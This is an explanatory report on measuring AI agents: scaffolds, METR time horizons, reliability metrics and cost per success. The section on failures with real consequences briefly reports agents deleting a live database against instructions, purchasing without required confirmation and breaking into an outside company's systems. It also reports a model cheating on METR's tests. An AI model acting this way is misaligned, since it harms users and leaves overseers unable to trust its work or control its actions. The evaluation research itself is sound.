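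The right scaffold for a leaderboard depends on its purpose. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that buyers look at results in the scaffold their business will use. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should test it in several scaffolds and take the best result. For comparing models, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, with everything else the same. In each case, the leaderboard should state which scaffold it used. A difference of two or three points between models in different scaffolds is not good evidence that one model is better.

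### Estimating a released model's full ability

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release faces a harder version of this problem, because the weights may stay fixed for years while many other people build better scaffolds around them. Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use the best available enhancements and still treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

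They also recommend a safety buffer, so that precautions begin before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger precautions while still failing most of the time.

The right size for the buffer is uncertain, but the evidence since 2023 suggests it should depend on the field. METR's comparison implies that a careful evaluator can match the best commercial scaffolds on software tasks, so a small buffer may be enough there. SpatialBench gives more reason for concern, because an evaluator who tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would have seen a score of 48%, while a specialist company's scaffold reached 62% on the same problems. Evaluators of dangerous abilities in biology should therefore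 probably work with people who know how to build tools for that field.

Even a test with several scaffolds can miss an easy improvement. To handle withdrawal cases in Huyut's bank test, the agents had to count the days since a customer signed a loan, and they got only 67% to 71% of these cases right in every scaffold. Review by a second copy of the model did not help, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates. A tool that counts the days between two dates would be trivial to write and would probably have fixed many of these errors, so the best of the five scores understates what the same model could do.

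## The length of task an agent can finish

It is hard to judge from a test score how much of a person's work an agent could do, and scores stop being informative once most models get close to 100%. METR therefore measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted as the time a person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

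### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anything from a second to about 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
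3. METR puts the model in a scaffold and makes six separate runs at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. Software fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
5. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

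horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% this is simply h, and at 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these figures alongside those of earlier models. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that it will succeed at about 89% of ten-minute tasks and roughly a quarter of eight-hour ones.

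### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work by itself. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, partly because it can write a program in one go and has to look up less.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run for about a third of the tasks and failed in every run for another third. Its results varied only on the remaining third, so repeated attempts would have helped much only on those tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same consistency across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the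 same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The human times come from people who were new to the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, so a two-hour task might take much less time for someone who already knows the code. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing each fault reveals another.

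### From one hour to the end of the scale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives old and new estimates for the same models. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last row comes from March 2026:

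| Model | Release | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 (48 min to 2 h 45) | 2 h 1 (1 h 14 to 3 h 21) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 (1 h 8 to 4 h 41) | 3 h 34 (1 h 57 to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 (1 h 50 to 21 h 8) | 5 h 20 (2 h 50 to 12 h 9) |
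| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | About 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed, so differences of that size between models mean little. The new tasks also changed the estimated rate of growth, but the choice of starting year mattered more:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
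| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR corrected a mistake in its analysis on 3 March 2026. Its software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty inflated the 50% horizons of recent models most, and removing it lowered them by up to 20% (Barry, METR note, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

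By then few tasks were hard enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires failures as well as successes, and METR had no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

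In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. If the 131-day doubling time had continued from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 50% horizon would have been more than 50 hours by November, somewhat longer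 than a working week. This extrapolation is at least as uncertain as the 12-hour estimate it starts from.

### Forecasts from 2025 and what happened

In March 2025, METR predicted from the seven-month trend that in under five years agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Kwa later specified that the extrapolation reaches a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030.

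The length of task agents could finish grew faster than that between February 2025 and February 2026. Doubling every seven months would have taken it from one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the forecast.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, instead overestimated progress. It included a curve on which the horizon grows faster than exponentially, and a commenter in tdo's thread read it as giving an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August. Barry's figures put Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes in early 2026, less than a third of the curve's value for two months earlier.

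Forecasters who followed these measurements closely also had trouble predicting them. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour 50% horizon by then, and that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured.

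We can't tell from the data which curve to extrapolate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the January 2026 data. The models fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The original seven-month forecast was a sensible use of six years of data, but it was off by a factor of almost four within a year.

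### How much the analysis matters

Barry thinks the small number of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and the confidence intervals already allow for it. They don't allow for other choices that METR could reasonably have made. These are some of the effects on Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the end of the scale:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
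|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Treat every run at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

In the second row, a better record on short tasks unexpectedly lowers the 50% horizon. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the software flattens the whole curve to fit them, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

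Training on public tasks might raise a model's score. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

The human times are rough. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably somewhat shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. The downward adjustment in the table corrects for this, but Barry regards the adjustment as very uncertain.

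*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a correction in the opposite direction. METR ignores attempts in which the person failed, though these failures suggest that a task is harder than the times from successful attempts imply. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

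This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. Errors that grow with the length of the task are a bigger problem, because they can change the slope. METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high, part of the apparent acceleration in 2025 isn't real. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, which is another possible bias of this kind, but there is no way to check this with the public data.

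### A step that was easier than it looked

In METR's formula, equal multiples of human time count as equal steps in difficulty, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is as large an advance as the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian question this assumption.

They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which could take any shape as long as difficulty never fell when tasks got longer:

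log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is a model's ability, while f and β are the same for all models. A fuller version also lets each task's difficulty differ from what its length predicts. Both versions predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried.

The fitted curve was close to METR's assumption except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models, so a model that could do the 3-minute ones could already do many of the 30-minute ones. A small improvement was therefore enough to raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30.

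This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new estimates are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the finding barely changes the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. But part of the climb from GPT-4's 4 minutes in 2023 to about an hour in early 2025 took less improvement than the chart suggests. Doubling times that start in 2023 or 2024 include that climb.

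Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon grew exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into human time, the chart almost matched METR's after rescaling. METR's line therefore seems to be a good record of general ability at these tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is poor. Longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or an unusually steep one, and nobody can know which without testing models on them.

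### Clean tasks with answers a program can check

The most serious doubts concern the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people widely share the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That argument works only if success at METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs.

METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score by program. Most jobs have few tasks like that. Kwa and colleagues found in the original study that agents did much worse on "messier" tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Kwa observes in a note for METR (2026) that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate performance in real work.

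The horizon also varies widely between fields, so there is no single "time horizon of AI", and METR does not claim to measure one. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, where models often misread the screen. In some fields, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model can do it. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

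Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' time horizons in real research work are many times shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The gap is a strong reason not to read the chart as a forecast of how soon a company can hand over its projects to agents, though it does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

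Cotra argues that one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, whereas a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects can be divided this way, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size, with some agents assigning parts to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Either way, a horizon of several months would be hard to interpret, because most human projects of that length involve working with other people and METR's tasks don't.

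### How much of the trend came without new base models

METR's chart compares released models, so the trend alone can't show how much agents improved without new base models, but some comparisons within METR's data help.

The scaffold seems to account for little of the recent growth. METR found no advantage for Claude Code and Codex over its own scaffolds. It also moved to different evaluation software in January 2026 and ran several models in both versions. On the larger task set, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in the old software and 119 in the new. On the original set, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These differences are small beside the twelvefold growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. However, all these comparisons are between competent scaffolds, and a model with no scaffold could not attempt most of the tasks.

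Post-training probably accounts for much more. The best available comparison is between GPT-4o and o3, which were released less than a year apart and are rumoured to share a base model. On the larger task set and in the same software, GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes and o3 had one of 119 minutes, about 24 times as long. If the rumour is right, nearly all of that gain came from further training and from the longer reasoning that the training made useful.

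A factor of 24 still exaggerates the improvement, because the horizon crossed most of the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where gains are easier. The timing of progress in 2025 is some further evidence that post-training mattered a lot. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and noted that the data were consistent with a single jump when o3 came out, followed by growth near the historical rate. Kwa and colleagues attributed the earlier progress to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability. Post-training can improve all three, but so can a better base model.

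There is much less public evidence about what caused the growth since o3. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's time-horizon estimate more than doubled, but a short gap between releases does not establish that the two models share a base. To separate the effects of base models and post-training, a developer would have to publish time horizons for several post-trained versions of one base model, and for several base models given the same post-training.

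## Reliability

An agent that attempts tasks as long as its 50% time horizon fails about half of them, which few businesses could accept. If an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, the agent has to get nearly all of them right. It also has to treat the same request the same way every time, which an average success rate doesn't measure.

### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure dependable success with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. (For pass@k, one success is enough.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent:

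pass^k = p^k

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row (0.9^8). To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Like pass@k, pass^k depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 43%, but one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The shop would much prefer the second agent, because the shop could learn which requests to keep for its staff.

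*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results for GPT-4o on τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service. The model succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts (pass^8) on only 25% of tasks. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model always passed or always failed a given task. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some requests dependably.

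Testers estimate pass^k in much the same way as pass@k, but count only the sets of k runs in which every run succeeds. With c successes in n runs:

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this estimate assumes earlier attempts change nothing for later ones. If the shop's agent has already refunded an order, the testers must restore the database before they try again.

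Reliability can also be measured by an agent's worst run. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where agents collected trade records from an unreliable database, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score, but its worst score was 0 out of 1. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

### Small errors over many steps

People often argue that agents can't do long tasks because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would get every step of a 100-step task right only 37% of the time (0.99^100), and would almost never succeed at a 1,000-step task.

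The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every error is fatal. In the agent loop, the model receives error messages and failed test results, and can often fix its mistakes. If the agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. The agent that fixed the shop's discount made a bad first edit but still finished correctly because another test exposed the problem. The compounding argument applies much more strongly to errors that nobody notices, such as a wrong figure in a report, or that nobody can reverse.

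The argument can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a step is equally easy in short and long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple sums in which each result fed into the next. In the first of four experiments, the small model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same steps began a chain of 48.

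OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did even worse in a similar comparison, where its success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew to 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen and about half for gpt-oss. The models had no tools or feedback, so this isn't a test of agents, but it suggests that multiplying success rates from short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

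### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's measurements. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, replaced the number of steps with the time a human would need, and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent succeeds half the time. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

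The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the formula:

horizon at p = T × log(1/p) / log 2

By this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, the 99% horizon a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

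In 2025 the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it had one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter. The fit is worse for most of the figures that METR has published since correcting its analysis in March 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
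|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 10% of its 50% horizon, whereas the model's prediction is 32%. Errors in the human times explain part of the gap. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a rough adjustment for these errors raises the ratio to between 17% and 20%, depending on which of four curves is fitted.

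### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which we can write as:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^a)

If a is 1, this is Ord's original model. If a is below 1, the chance of failing in each minute falls as the task continues. Hamilton's estimates of a were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6. A value of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at 15% of T, which is much closer to METR's recent figures than the result from Ord's model. The estimate for people was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

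At high success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve gives. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. We therefore don't have even a rough estimate of the horizon for work that requires 99% reliability.

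Zhao disputes that a value of a below 1 shows that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. If agents fail at a constant rate within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 10 hours, average success will be 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks and 47% on three-hour tasks. Treating these as one group makes the chance of failing appear to fall from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second and 16% in the third, even though it stays constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

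Repeated runs at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao reanalysed METR's runs and found no sign that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and some signs that it rises for the strongest models. But this reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one, which was false in Zhao's own experiments. How the failure rate changes during real agent work is still unknown.

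Repeated runs give a useful measure of an agent's dependability. Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about eight times shorter for a model with GPT-5's curve. The measured drop is smaller, again because an agent's runs at the same task often all end the same way.

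### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers mean more by reliability than succeeding repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to define twelve measures in four groups. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means knowing when a failure is likely. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

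Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 practical questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which were left after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

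The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Group | Measure | What it compares | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | How often each run uses each kind of action | 0.77–0.90 |
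| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success with original and changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success with original and reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
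| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence after successes and after failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and result on each task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

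Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and the shop's agent approves it in three runs out of five. Then p is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, close to the minimum. Four approvals would score 0.36 and five would score 1. An agent that always refuses the refund would also score 1, because the formula measures consistency separately from correctness. An earlier version of the paper used a formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Princeton corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

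### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues score overall reliability by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. By late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker doesn't yet include the stronger models released since, so the finding may be out of date.

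How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how improvement is measured. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the weakest agent scores high on reliability partly because it fails consistently, which leaves less room for improvement. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents, the failure rate falls by 70% and the distance from perfect reliability falls by 58%. Reliability still improves more slowly than accuracy by this measure, but the difference is much smaller.

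Some individual measures are more worrying than the average. Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports more confidence after a randomly chosen success than after a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80% accuracy, scored just 0.54, so a user couldn't rely on its confidence to decide which results to check. Its calibration was much better, at 0.80, but that means only that its confidence was about right on average.

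The agents also handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. They usually took similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same task in more ways. Recent models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

These results come from only two tests, each run with one scaffold, and another scaffold could have given quite different results. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among τ-bench's own four scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of models. The language model that judged safety may also have made mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token selection where possible, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than those tested.

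The weights are a matter of judgement too. The overall score weights its three groups equally, though a bank might care mostly about consistency and a novelist would want a writing assistant's output to vary. The score leaves out safety because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%. This is sensible, but an agent could have the highest overall score and still be too dangerous to use.

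Very high accuracy might make these measures unnecessary. In *New Paper*, their post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. The threshold is their own judgement, and much everyday work has lower stakes.

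### Failures with real consequences

Rabanser and colleagues begin with failures that a success rate would not have predicted. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The same year, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the user confirmation it was supposed to ask for. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation broke into an outside company's systems.

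In a success rate, each of these runs would count as at most one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer. In the Replit and Operator cases, existing rules also failed to stop the agents' actions.

### What a scaffold can prevent

Developers can reduce the damage from such failures without changing the model, but most of the protections limit what the agent can do by itself. Permissions are the strictest protection. A prompt instruction not to delete the live database only makes deletion less likely, whereas a scaffold with no access to the database can't delete it, whatever the model outputs. Without that access, the agent also can't repair the database, so a person has to do it.

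With confirmation, the agent prepares an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. This is more reliable when the scaffold blocks every payment until the user approves it, because a model that decides when to ask can fail to ask. But the run stops until somebody answers, and people may get tired of answering. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users often let it run without approvals. The shop could limit interruptions by requiring approval only for refunds above a certain amount, though the agent could still get many small refunds wrong.

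Tests restrict an agent's autonomy less, since the agent can run them and correct its own work before anyone sees it. They help only if they run in time and cover the right things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore proposes measuring the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, separately for each type of requirement, so that many easy checks can't hide a missing one. This share doesn't measure the quality of the checks.

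An agent may also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is far beyond the range that METR can measure reliably. A business that relied on the same kind of test could accept work that the agent had not done.

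Of the possible safeguards, an undo function restricts an agent's autonomy the least, because the agent can act first and a person can reverse the result later. Code can be restored from version histories and databases from backups, and a shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending the money. However, somebody has to notice the error in time, and some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a private document to a stranger.

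How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The low discrimination scores suggest that an agent that handed a person only the cases it was unsure about would often choose the wrong ones.

Another, more speculative suggestion is that agents could try many strategies during development and then follow one fixed plan once deployed. This would make them more consistent and easier to audit. It would also make them much like workflows, which handle unplanned events poorly.

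## Cost and speed

An agent that often fails can still be worth using if each attempt is cheap and somebody can catch the failures quickly. Even an agent that works much faster than a person can save no time if somebody has to spend long enough writing the instructions and checking the result. This human work is easy to leave out when estimating either cost or speed.

### What a run costs

Companies usually charge three rates for a model's tokens: the highest for text the model writes, a lower one for text it reads for the first time, and the lowest for cached text, which the company's servers have stored from an earlier call. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the ordinary price.

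The discount matters because the agent loop sends the whole context to the model again at every step. Suppose the online shop's agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500. Suppose also that a million tokens cost $3 when new, $0.30 when cached and $15 when the model writes them:

| | Run of 50 steps | Run of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
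| New text read | 108,000 tokens, $0.32 | 208,000 tokens, $0.62 |
| Old text reread | 2.8 million tokens, $0.85 | 10.7 million tokens, $3.21 |
| Text written | 25,000 tokens, $0.38 | 50,000 tokens, $0.75 |
| Total | $1.55 | $4.58 |

The run with twice as many steps costs about three times as much, because the amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Without the discount for cached text, the longer run would cost about $33. Long contexts also strain the chips' fastest memory, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so companies have to move some of the stored data to slower memory.

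The developer may also pay for tools, such as a search service or the computer that runs the tests. A team of agents multiplies most of these costs.

### The cost of each success

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. Somebody has to pay for every attempt and review it, so:

cost per success = (run cost + review cost) / p

Suppose a run by the shop's agent costs $2, and the programmer spends $10 worth of time checking the result. Each success then costs $30 on average if the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and $15 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

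Cheaper tokens help much less in this example. Even if the run were free, review would still cost $25 per success at the 40% success rate. A stronger model that cost $5 per run and succeeded 80% of the time would lower the total cost per success to $18.75. Good automatic tests could help most. If they cut the cost of review to $1 per run, the original agent would cost $7.50 per success.

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Neither is quite true. A wrong refund that nobody notices has a cost of its own, and agents tend to fail at the same tasks again and again. The programmer may therefore prefer to let the agent try once and do the job by hand if it fails. The average cost is then:

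run cost + review cost + (1 − p) × cost by hand

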